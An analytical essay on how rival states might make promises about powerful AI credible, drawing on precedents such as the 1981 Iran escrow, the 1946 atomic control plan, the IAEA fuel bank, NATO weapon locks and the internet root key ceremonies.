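This reply depends on the custodian being willing to act despite the danger. The Bank of England risked almost nothing in 1981 by paying Iran. A small country that blew up thousands of American chips would be punishing a superpower that had just shown it was willing and able to crush its opponents. It might prefer to wait for more evidence. Belgium hesitated over Russia's money because of a possible lawsuit, and angering a superpower would be far more frightening. The United States would have the opposite worry,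 that the custodian might take the chips without any breach.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that the idea is not ready. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and that it is not at all obvious the country should.

### Weapons and assets that lock themselves

Besides escrow and writing respect for sovereignty into AI models, Patell and Guest consider two devices that would leave less to a custodian's courage.

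An active shield is a weapon locked so that it can fire only in response to an attack. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in 1987. If it worked, the owner could not use the weapon to strike first, whoever was in office. Rivals would need a way to confirm that the lock was real, that nobody had tampered with it, and that the owner was not building unlocked replacements. The locked weapons would also have to make up a large share of the arsenal, or the owner could attack with the rest.

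Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by locking or destroying the attacker's own key assets if sensors detected the strike. Patell and Guest's simple example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centers. The mechanism works like escrow with a machine as the custodian, which nobody can bribe or frighten. However, the owner could train new AI systems that have no such switch. The mechanism could also treat training them as a breach, but somebody would first have to detect it.

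Both devices need a reliable way to tell who attacked whom, and each side has a reason to fool it:

| Arrangement | What the owner might fake or hide | What the rival might fake or hide |
|---|---|---|
| Active shield | Fake an attack on itself, so that its weapons unlock | Hide a real attack, so that the weapons stay locked |
| Automatic degradation | Hide its own first strike | Fake a first strike, so that the owner loses its assets |

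An attack may be easier to hide than to fake if hiding it only requires jamming a sensor and faking it requires forging a message that looks authentic. With radar or earthquake sensors, however, creating a false signal may be easier than suppressing every true one. Negotiators would also have a motive to propose tests that their own engineers had secretly learned to beat.

Patell and Guest point out that a narrower rule is harder to fool. A missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace, which depends only on detecting its own location. But the missile then couldn't be used to retaliate against that country, so the rule would remove the threat that deters the country from attacking. The rule suits defensive interceptors better than the missiles that rivals fear most.

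False alarms are another danger. Suppose a detector checks once a day and wrongly reports a first strike once in 10,000 checks. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999<sup>3,650</sup>, or about 31 percent. Locking the assets for a limited time would make such a mistake less disastrous but would also weaken the punishment. A human override would help, though a state powerful enough to attack might also force somebody to use it.

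The closest real precedent again involves Iran. Under a 2015 UN resolution, any party to the nuclear deal could report that Iran was seriously violating it, and UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends could not protect it. The United States tried to use this "snapback" in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but most of the Council replied that it was no longer a party. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025. The sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognize them. The Council no longer had to agree on whether to punish Iran, but the parties still disputed who was allowed to trigger the snapback.

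### A promise that has to last

In the 1981 declaration, the United States also pledged that "from now on" it would not intervene, politically or militarily, in Iran's internal affairs. Iran had insisted on the words "from now on", but no money backed the pledge and nobody had the job of certifying a breach. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and in 2026 the two countries fought a war, which the memorandum in Axios' *READ* (2026) declared over that June. Whether the United States broke its pledge is open to dispute in a way that whether the 52 hostages had boarded a plane was not. An American lawyer could argue that a nuclear program is not an internal affair, or that Iran's own conduct had released the United States from the pledge.

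A 2023 prisoner exchange combined both kinds of promise. The United States let about $6 billion of Iranian funds move from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar, for spending only on humanitarian goods, according to The Algemeiner's *US Allows $6 Billion Transfer as Part of Iran Prisoner Swap* (2023). The prisoners went home in September. In October, after Hamas attacked Israel, American officials said they had agreed with Qatar to stop Iran from using the money. The United States had already received everything it was promised, but Iran still needed continued permission to spend the funds.

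A promise not to abuse powerful AI has the same weakness, because the rival gives up its chance to act early and then must rely on American restraint for years. But the promise may only have to last until the rival catches up or the two sides reach a broader settlement. A shorter promise would leave less time for a change of leaders or a false alarm, and the chips would lose less value.

The choice of trigger could also make a long promise more like the 1981 exchange. The parties could agree that the United States forfeits the chips if it turns inspectors away from a listed data center, instead of waiting for an attack. Refused entry is almost as easy to verify as a departing plane, and the custodian would be acting before the United States had won anything. The custodian could first suspend remote access, then destroy chips only if inspectors were still kept out. But this would protect the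 rival only against what happens in the listed data centers, because the United States could admit every inspector on time while training a more dangerous model somewhere else.

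## International ownership in the 1946 atomic plan and the nuclear fuel bank

In early 1946, five American advisers concluded that inspecting national plants would never be enough to stop countries from building atomic bombs. They wanted an international body to own the dangerous mines and plants. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, took a version of this plan to the United Nations in June, but the plan had failed by early 1947. Decades later, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, took a much more modest step by setting up a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan.

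### Why the advisers gave up on inspection

Historians call the advisers' work the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the State Department official whose committee appointed them, and David Lilienthal, their chairman. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the best known of the five advisers. The group first tried to design an inspection system, but in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard.

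Inspectors would have to work out what a plant's owners intended, because reactor fuel and bomb material come from much the same mines and plants. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. They would be foreigners prying into industrial secrets, and their motive would be "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Good scientists would avoid the job, leaving it to weaker ones who would not recognize a new kind of factory.

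The advisers therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that enrich uranium and the reactors that make plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. With a license, countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run research reactors and some power reactors. The advisers estimated that the Authority's own plants would produce about half of all atomic power.

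International ownership would make cheating much easier to recognize. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a "red light", whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority would also offer interesting work, so it could attract scientists who would keep up with the field.

The line between safe and dangerous work relied partly on "denaturing", which meant adding something to the fuel to make it useless for bombs. The advisers knew that a skilled country could remove the additive. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of this history for lessons about AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) say that denaturing does not really work. That is fair for plutonium but too harsh for uranium, because diluted uranium is useless in a bomb until someone enriches it again.

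### What a country would gain by seizing a plant

Under the advisers' plan, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs. The advisers did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against the host country, because a UN guard could be "little more than a token". *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, estimates that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war.

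Under this plan, a country that attempted a seizure would almost certainly succeed but gain little from it, whereas most safeguards make a breach less likely to succeed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Authority has ten identical plants, two in each of five countries. Each plant takes a year to convert before it can supply bombs, and then supplies ten a year. Country A seizes its two plants, and the other four respond by taking over their eight. A's lead is the number of bombs it can make before the others make their first.

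| What happens | A starts producing | The others start producing | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others react within a month | Month 12 | Month 13 | About 2 bombs |
| The others hesitate for six months | Month 12 | Month 18 | 10 bombs |
| A has prepared secretly and needs only six months; the others react within a month | Month 6 | Month 13 | About 12 bombs |

After that, A makes 20 bombs a year and the others together make 80. If all ten plants had been in A, it would make 100 a year while the others built their first plants.

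Spreading the plants therefore works well only if the other countries act fast and country A has not prepared in secret. Even then, four other countries respond to A's seizure by making bombs of their own. The fallback was an arms race from a roughly equal start. That was still better than the situation in 1946, when, as the advisers admitted, other countries had to rely on America's peaceful intentions or start secret programs of their own.

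The plan was vaguer about misuse by the Authority, which would know more about bombs than any government. The advisers suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee the Authority as congressional committees oversee American agencies.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan. In his June 14 speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offenses such as seizing a plant. Baruch's plan also barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect an offender. He thought a country might have a bomb 12 months after seizing a plant, or much sooner if it had prepared secretly, which left little time for debate. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he left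 more of the mining to private companies and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal on June 19. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Gromyko later said the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

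The two sides argued a lot about the veto, although it probably mattered less than they claimed. War was the only punishment likely to stop a great power, and the veto could not prevent other countries from threatening war. According to a US military paper in the archive of DTIC, the Pentagon's technical library, any control system would give about a year's warning at most. The paper listed war among the necessary sanctions. Still, the Soviet Union had reason to want a veto in a UN where the United States and its allies had most of the votes. One of its advisers, the physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn, expected any controlling organization to be American in practice.

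On December 30, 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, according to a US document archived by the advocacy group ICAAD. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A history of the bomb published by OSTI, a US Energy Department office, dates the vote to December 31, probably because the Commission sent its report to the Security Council that day. The Soviet Union could veto the plan there, and the UN gave up on it after token debate.

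### Who gives up an advantage first

The Americans wanted working controls before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviets wanted the bombs gone before they discussed controls, and either order would have left one side exposed.

| Plan | What happens first | What the other side still has |
|---|---|---|
| American | The Soviet Union reveals its uranium and lets in surveyors | The United States has its bombs and plants, and can make more bombs until an agreed date |
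| Soviet | The United States destroys its bombs | The Soviet Union has a secret bomb program in a closed country, and a very large army |

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected to the order of steps in the American plan. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, America's ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the process. The advisers had presented this as an advantage, since the United States would still have plants on its own soil if the plan collapsed partway.

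Smaller steps would not have solved the problem, because some concessions are permanent. Once surveyors had found a Soviet mine, the Soviet Union could not hide it again, but the United States could rebuild bombs it had destroyed as long as it kept its plants and staff. The Americans had to make one permanent concession early, by explaining some of their science. Acheson's committee thought this might save a capable rival as much as a year of a five-year program.

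Openness also carried military risks for both sides. Some American generals favored a preventive war, so Soviet leaders had good reason to worry that a survey could be used as a list of targets. The United States was hiding how few bombs it had (13 at the end of 1947).

An escrow like the one that freed the American hostages in 1981 would have been hard to arrange. A neutral country could have held the American bombs during the survey of the world's uranium, but it would have become a nuclear power, because bombs did not yet have locks that required a code. The survey would also have taken years, whereas the hostage exchange was over within hours.

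An agreement on AI could easily repeat the order of steps in the American plan, with the weaker side listing its data centers while the leader keeps its best model until the end. A fairer agreement would have both sides list their data centers at the same time and the leader stop training larger models when inspections begin. The leader could resume training if the deal failed, so it would risk only part of its lead.

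### Why the plan failed

Some historians put much of the blame for the plan's failure on the American terms, and one view is that Baruch designed it as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several causes of failure, each sufficient on its own, and that better terms probably would not have saved it. The two governments were already quarreling over Eastern Europe and Iran. Many American officials also expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

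The Soviet evidence supports the more pessimistic view. Documents from Stalin's files, in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection, show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up on building his own bomb.

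A more generous American offer would therefore probably have failed too, though it would have made Stalin's position clearer. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the two sides might have reached a deal more easily if they had been equally strong. An AI treaty may likewise become easier to reach once the weaker side has nearly caught up, but by then there will be two dangerous programs to control.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

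A country that buys fuel for its reactors may worry that its supplier will cut it off for political reasons. It could protect itself by building an enrichment plant, but the same plant could make bomb material. The IAEA's fuel bank offers another form of protection by storing low-enriched uranium, which works in power reactors but would need much more enrichment to be used in a bomb.

The IAEA's board authorized the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it the following July. The Express Tribune put the bank's cost at about $150 million, enough to buy the uranium and run the bank for ten years. The money came from voluntary contributions, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and almost as much from the US government. The European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the United Arab Emirates also contributed,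 according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*.

The bank holds 90 metric tons of uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in northeastern Kazakhstan, enough to fuel one large reactor, which can power a big city for three years. The IAEA owns and controls the uranium, while Kazakhstan operates the storage site under its own safety and security laws. The legal basis is a host-state agreement, a technical agreement with the government and a contract with the plant.

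Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the IAEA also needed neighboring countries' help to move the fuel. The Arms Control Association's *Kazakhstan Approved as Fuel Bank Site* (2015) reports that the IAEA's board approved a transport agreement with Russia on June 11, 2015, along with the host-state agreement. The IAEA later made a transport agreement with China. Russia is a major seller of reactor fuel, so a customer it had cut off might need China to let the replacement fuel through.

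The bank releases uranium only to a country that has lost its supply in exceptional circumstances and cannot replace it on the market, from another government or in any other way, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*. The country must also accept IAEA safeguards on its nuclear material, have no unresolved case before the agency's board, and pay the market price.

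No country has asked for any of the uranium since the bank opened in 2019, the plant said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. A reserve can reassure people without being used, so the lack of requests does not make the bank a failure. But it also means nobody has tested whether the IAEA would release the fuel in a bitter political dispute, or whether neighboring countries would let it through.

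Kazakhstan was a good choice of host because it is the world's largest uranium producer and would gain almost nothing by stealing the bank's 90 tons of uranium, which it could not put straight into a bomb. A similar host for AI is harder to find. The countries with so much computing power that a little more would not tempt them are the United States and China, the two that most need reassurance about each other.

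An AI version of the fuel bank could guarantee computing time, or access to a fairly safe model, to countries that agreed not to build the most dangerous systems. Anthropic's foreign customers might have wanted something like this when the June 2026 export letter cut them off. Unlike uranium, the model would need regular replacement, so the bank would keep depending on the companies or governments that make new ones.

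### Iran's uranium

Before the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers prefer. Inspectors have been unable to confirm how much of it survived. Russia repeatedly offered to store the uranium, and Kazakhstan also offered in 2026, Chapple reported in *Project Sapphire*.

Neither offer had led to a transfer by November 2026. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would "not remove a single atom" and had told Moscow so, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). He said Iran wanted the uranium for nuclear-powered ships and submarines. Vesti.az's *Иран заявил об отказе передавать обогащенный уран России* relayed a report that Iran might agree to lower its enrichment to 3.67 percent,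 a level suitable for power reactors.

Iran had accepted foreign custody before. In December 2015 it shipped about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia under its nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018 and brought back its sanctions, but Iran had already given up the uranium. After that and two rounds of bombing, Iran had little reason to give up its stockpile first again. Even if a custodian in Kazakhstan promised to keep the uranium safe, it could not guarantee that the United States would keep its side of a deal.

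### Would the plan work for data centers?

The 1946 plan depended on uranium being scarce. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits are uncommon. The advisers wrote that control would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Advanced AI chips are similarly scarce because only a few factories can make them, but companies already own millions and use many for ordinary business.

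That makes the advisers' "red light" harder to copy. Rivals could still treat any unregistered data center above a certain size as a violation, whatever it was doing, so they would not have to guess its owner's intentions. But an authority that owned every large data center would take over a big private industry. In 1946 governments already owned most of what mattered, and nobody had built a business on atomic power.

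Large data centers, like uranium plants, are physically large. Satellites and power companies can detect their enormous buildings, cooling equipment and electricity use. But a model's weights take up very little physical space, so inspectors might find the machines that train a powerful model but miss a stolen copy running on a smaller set of chips elsewhere.

Seizing an AI data center would also give other countries much less warning than seizing a uranium plant. The country that took it might be using the model within hours, while a uranium plant would take about a year to convert. If each member of a joint project had its own data center and a complete copy of the model, the others could respond just as fast, but only if they noticed the seizure and agreed to act. A month's hesitation, which gave the seizing country about two bombs in the example above, would with AI give it a month of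 unrestricted use of the world's most powerful model.

Finally, dangerous AI work may not always need large facilities. The enrichment plants of 1946 were huge and used a great deal of power, but the advisers warned that this was "not a law of nature". Centrifuges later did the same work with a small fraction of the electricity, and Iran put some of its centrifuges inside a mountain. AI developers likewise keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. An agreement that covered only data centers above a fixed size would therefore miss more of the dangerous work every year. Its members would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would force inspectors to visit more buildings that had nothing to do with advanced AI.

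## Control by several keys over NATO's nuclear weapons and the internet's root

The advisers of 1946 assumed that a host country could always seize an atomic plant on its soil. By 1960 the United States had the same problem with its nuclear weapons, many of which were on allies' territory and some on allies' aircraft. It responded by fitting them with coded locks. The internet's naming system depends on a cryptographic key that an American nonprofit normally uses only in the presence of volunteers from several countries. Both arrangements are forms of threshold control, in which a set number of key holders must act together.

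### Two keys for the missiles in Britain

In March 1957 Britain agreed to take American Thor missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union. The Americans had wanted to man the sites themselves, but this was awkward for the British government at home, according to the Harrington Museum's *THOR IN THE UNITED KINGDOM*. Under the compromise, the Royal Air Force operated the missiles, and the United States kept control of the warheads because the McMahon Act, a 1946 American law, restricted the sharing of nuclear weapons. Sixty missiles arrived, starting in August 1958, according to a short history by Kirtland Air Force Base.

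A British officer's key started the launch of a Thor missile and an American officer's key armed its warhead, so neither country could carry out a nuclear strike with the missiles without the other. Using archives and British officers' testimony, Twigg and Scott (2000) found that the Thors were still at a high state of readiness during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

The arrangement was weak because both keys were at the same site, on a British base, where British troops could have taken the American's key from him. Nobody seriously expected Britain to do this, but American officials were less sure about some other allies.

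### Thin guards and coded locks

Several NATO air forces kept planes on alert loaded with American bombs. American soldiers guarded the bombs, so the United States formally kept custody, but some members of Congress thought this was custody in name only. Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, recalls that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, met officials in secret on February 2, 1960. A New York newspaper published the story the next morning, and President Eisenhower had to discuss the custody of weapons in allied countries publicly that day.

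Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in November and December 1960. At one base they found loaded allied fighters guarded by a single young American sentry with a rifle. The committee later stated that its report to the president had recommended electronic devices to improve both custody and command. Two of its consultants, the weapons scientists Harold Agnew and John Foster, had been looking into such devices since 1960.

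A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Officials disagreed about how much it would help. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought custody was already satisfactory and distrusted anything that might bypass the chain of command. An official named Pender pointed out that a lock could not prevent an ally from seizing a weapon, but would "probably remove the primary motive for seizure", according to a National Security Archive history that OpEdNews reposted.

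*White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that on May 1, 1962, officials told the committee that President Kennedy had decided to resume sending weapons to allied forces. Five weeks later he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). The order covered weapons that American forces operated as well as those assigned to allies, so the locks also guarded against a rogue American commander. The committee supported the locks but worried about installing them in every weapon system before anyone had experience with them. The government asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce them.

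| Weapon | Who can stop a launch | Who can start one |
|---|---|---|
| Thor missile in Britain | Either country, by withholding its key | Both together |
| American bomb on an ally's plane, without a lock | The ally, or the American guards if they can hold off the ally's troops | Both together, or perhaps the ally alone if it overpowers the guards |
| The same bomb with a lock | The United States by withholding the code, or the ally by keeping the plane on the ground | Both together |
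| Locked American bomb on an American plane | The United States; the host can only object or block the runway | The United States alone |

Two keys protected Britain and the United States from each other, but they did nothing for the Soviet Union, which the weapons were aimed at. Rivals who want reassurance from divided control have to hold some of the keys themselves.

A lock's security also depends on the people who set its code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes for its long-range missiles in the United States set to eight zeros until 1977, so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The Air Force denied this.

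### What a thief gains from a locked bomb

For the first few days, a host that seized a locked weapon could threaten people with it but could not detonate it. Within weeks or months, its engineers might take the weapon apart, study the design and look for a way around the lock. Later locks made this harder, for example by disabling the weapon after several wrong codes. But no lock prevents a thief with enough time and skill from removing the uranium or plutonium and building a new bomb around it.

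The lock therefore gives the owner time, much as the year needed to convert a seized plant did in the 1946 plan. The owner can use it to negotiate, send troops or destroy the weapon. In July 2016, during a failed coup, the Turkish authorities cut outside power to Incirlik air base, where the United States reportedly stored about 50 bombs, and then arrested the base's Turkish commander. There was no known attempt to take the bombs, and the locks gave the United States one less reason to take drastic action.

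Encryption should protect stolen model weights for longer than a lock protects a stolen bomb, because a thief can salvage uranium from a locked bomb but has no such material to salvage from an encrypted file. Encryption may not protect a model that is running when it is seized.

### What the root key does

The domain name system is the internet's address book. When someone types a name ending in .org, a computer called a resolver looks up the numerical address of the right machine. It starts from the root zone, a short public list that shows where to find the records for .org, .de, .ru and every other ending. An attacker who altered the answers in transit could send people to fake websites.

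Digital signatures guard against this. The holder of a private key signs data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed it. Many resolvers have the root's public key built in. The matching private key, called the key signing key or root key, signs a second key, which the American company Verisign uses to sign the list. A thief with the root key could make a false list that resolvers would accept, but would still have to get it to them, for instance by controlling a victim's network connection.

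The root key's custodian is ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a nonprofit based in California. An ICANN affiliate looks after the key as part of a set of duties known as IANA. The key cannot switch off the internet, and it does not determine what is on the list.

### A signing ceremony

IANA keeps copies of the key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each hosts two ceremonies a year. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven trusted people in four different roles. A ceremony goes roughly like this:

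1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter, CircleID (2023) explains.
2. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together.
3. Two safe controllers open two safes. One contains hardware security modules, sealed devices that store the key and can erase it if someone tampers with them. The other contains deposit boxes.
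4. Three of the site's seven crypto officers, who are outside volunteers, take smart cards from the boxes. Each box needs the officer's key and the administrator's, according to the hosting company Stackscale.
5. The cards activate a module, which never connects to a network. Those present check a short fingerprint of Verisign's file to make sure it is the right one, and the module signs it.
6. Staff return the equipment to numbered bags that show tampering, and lock the safes.

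The latest ceremony took place in Culpeper on November 12, 2026, and produced signatures for the first quarter of 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) makes the annotated script, software, logs and footage from three cameras available to the public. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists the destruction of two security modules on the agenda for the previous ceremony, held in El Segundo in August.

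The volunteers cannot be closely affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 crypto officers, seven for each site, from countries including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and Sweden. A Russian served as one from 2010 to 2023. The officers' job is to bring their deposit-box keys, watch closely and tell the technical community afterwards whether the staff followed the rules. They never handle the root key.

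Seven other people hold recovery shares on smart cards, in case every security module fails. Any five of the seven can unlock an encrypted backup of the root key. Each keeps their card somewhere safe, away from the two sites, and sends IANA evidence every year that it is still there. The holders do not attend the ordinary ceremonies.

IANA also replaces the key from time to time. KSK-2024 took over on October 11, 2026, from a key that had been signing since 2018. This was the second change since the system began in 2010, though IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* sets a target of one every three years. The new public key had been available to resolvers since January 2025, and ICANN reported in July 2026 that more than 95 percent of the resolvers that send data had accepted it. ICANN announced on October 15 that the change was complete and that it was looking into reports of some affected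 systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

### How to split a secret

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better way to divide a secret number between people than the obvious one of giving each person some of the digits. When the digits are split, every holder knows part of the secret, and losing one piece loses the whole. Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while any number of lines pass through a single point.

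Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which works like a clock with 11 hours numbered 0 to 10, so that 13 becomes 2. The dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Each person gets the height at another point:

| Person | x | 7 + 3x | Share (mod 11) |
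|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Chloe | 3 | 16 | 5 |

Any two can work backwards:

- Ana and Ben are one step apart. The slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from Ana's share gives 10 − 3 = 7.
- Ben and Chloe are also one step apart. The slope is 5 − 2 = 3. Two steps back from Ben's share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7.
- Ana and Chloe are two steps apart. The rise is 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6, so each step is 3. One step back from Ana's share again gives 7.

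From her share alone, Ana knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so she learns nothing about the secret. The same is true of Ben and Chloe.

The dealer uses a parabola instead of a line to require three people, and a curve with two more terms than the parabola to require five. Real systems use enormous numbers in place of 11 so that nobody can guess the secret.

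Once enough people combine their shares, though, the whole key exists on one machine, and whoever controls that machine could copy it. Designers can reduce this risk by combining the shares inside a sealed device, or by using methods that let the holders produce a signature together without assembling the key.

### How many holders it should take

A low threshold makes collusion easier, and a high one makes deadlock more likely. Suppose there are seven holders, each with a 5 percent chance of being corrupt and a 20 percent chance of being unable to come. The 5 percent is IANA's own assumption, and the 20 percent is invented. If these chances are independent, the risks are:

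| Holders needed | Enough are corrupt | Too few can come |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 78,000 |
| 3 of 7 | 1 in 266 | 1 in 214 |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 166,000 | 1 in 7 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 4 in 5 |

IANA's choices therefore look sensible. It requires three officers every quarter and adds staff in other roles to make up for the weaker protection. Recovery requires five because it should almost never happen, and a delay is more tolerable than letting a thief use a backup.

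The harm a deadlock does depends on the asset. Firing the Thor missiles required both key holders, so a disagreement between London and Washington left them unfired, which was usually the better outcome. If nobody could sign for the root, the existing signatures would expire, and resolvers that check them would stop finding websites. Each ceremony produces signatures for a little over three months, according to LACNIC's *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root*, so there would be some time to resolve a deadlock. Rivals who divided the keys to an AI model's weights would have to decide how harmful it would be if nobody could run the model.

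The same numbers determine who has a veto. If five of seven holders must agree, it takes three to block. Only one of the recovery holders is from China. Five are from the United States, New Zealand, Denmark and the Czech Republic, so holders from America and friendly countries could supply enough cards without the Chinese holder. The holders serve as individuals and take no instructions from their governments, but a Chinese official designing a similar scheme for something more dangerous would ask for three seats, enough to block.

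### Getting around the key holders

IANA puts the chance that a dishonest group could assemble the necessary people at less than one in a million. That calculation treats each person's honesty as independent of the others', which is reasonable for bribery but not for coercion. The administrators, witnesses and safe controllers work for ICANN or its affiliate, in the United States. Even a 1 percent chance that the US government would secretly order them to cooperate and that they would obey would be ten thousand times larger than one in a million.

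The staff would still need the smart cards, but those are in a safe in their own building, in boxes they could drill open. If the officers cannot attend and the signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) tells staff to drill the boxes open and film themselves doing it. If neither site is accessible, staff may create a temporary key somewhere else and publish it.

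These rules exist for good reasons. A safe lock once failed and held up a ceremony for two days, and in 2020 the pandemic kept the officers at home, so some posted their keys to the staff and watched by video. But under these rules the volunteers have no true veto. They are mainly witnesses, who would notice a drilled box or a broken seal at the next ceremony and could report it publicly. The recovery holders have a stronger position because their cards are out of the custodian's reach, but staff can avoid needing the cards by making a new key.

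One of the crypto officers worries in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that both sites are in the United States, whose government could keep foreign officers out. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires officers who need an American visa to hold one. A travel ban would remove most of the foreign witnesses, but it would not stop the signing, because the staff could invoke the emergency rules. The officer suggests adding a site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. That would be an improvement, provided staff there could refuse an order from California.

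### Ukraine's request of 2022

On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's deputy prime minister Mykhailo Fedorov wrote to ICANN to ask for help stopping Russian propaganda. He asked it to revoke the domain endings .ru, .рф and .su, help cancel the security certificates of websites that used them, and shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg (Fedorov, 2022).

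ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request within days. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*, he wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and acted to keep the internet's workings out of politics. For country endings, ICANN mostly checks requests from authorized people in the country concerned, and the agreed policies do not let it disconnect an ending unilaterally, according to the passage quoted in internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022). Marby also argued that taking sides would destroy trust in a system that works only because everyone uses it.

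The Independent's *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine's demand* quotes him telling Ukraine that "no one actor" could control the internet or shut it down. This is true of the internet as a whole but less true of the root zone. ICANN and Verisign together could have deleted .ru from it, and within a few days most of the world's resolvers would have stopped finding Russian sites.

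The key holders would have had no say in removing .ru. They witness the signing of Verisign's key, and Verisign then signs each new version of the list without them, so a list with .ru missing would still have carried valid signatures. The safes and smart cards protect the key from theft, but ICANN's policies and contracts determine what is signed. Dividing the keys to an AI model would likewise not settle who has authority over its use.

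Still, ICANN's refusal is good evidence of neutrality, because it came as Western governments were freezing Russia's reserves and American public opinion strongly favored Ukraine. But the US government had not ordered ICANN to act, so we don't know whether ICANN would have resisted such an order. Until 2016 the Commerce Department had to approve changes to the root zone. That year an American appeals court refused to let victims of terrorism take over Iran's country domain, .ir, to satisfy judgments against Iran, partly because this would have harmed others who relied on the system. American courts have so far been careful with the root, though Congress could change the law they apply.

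### Leaving a false root

Rivals accept this arrangement mostly because they could manage without it. The root zone is public, so anyone can compare today's list with yesterday's. If .ru vanished, network operators would notice within hours, and Russia and its allies could switch their resolvers to a different list signed with a different key. Russia passed a law in 2019 to prepare a national naming system for such an emergency. After a split, the same name might lead to different places depending on which list a network used. The split would hurt everyone, but ICANN would lose the most, because its authority depends on others choosing to use its list.

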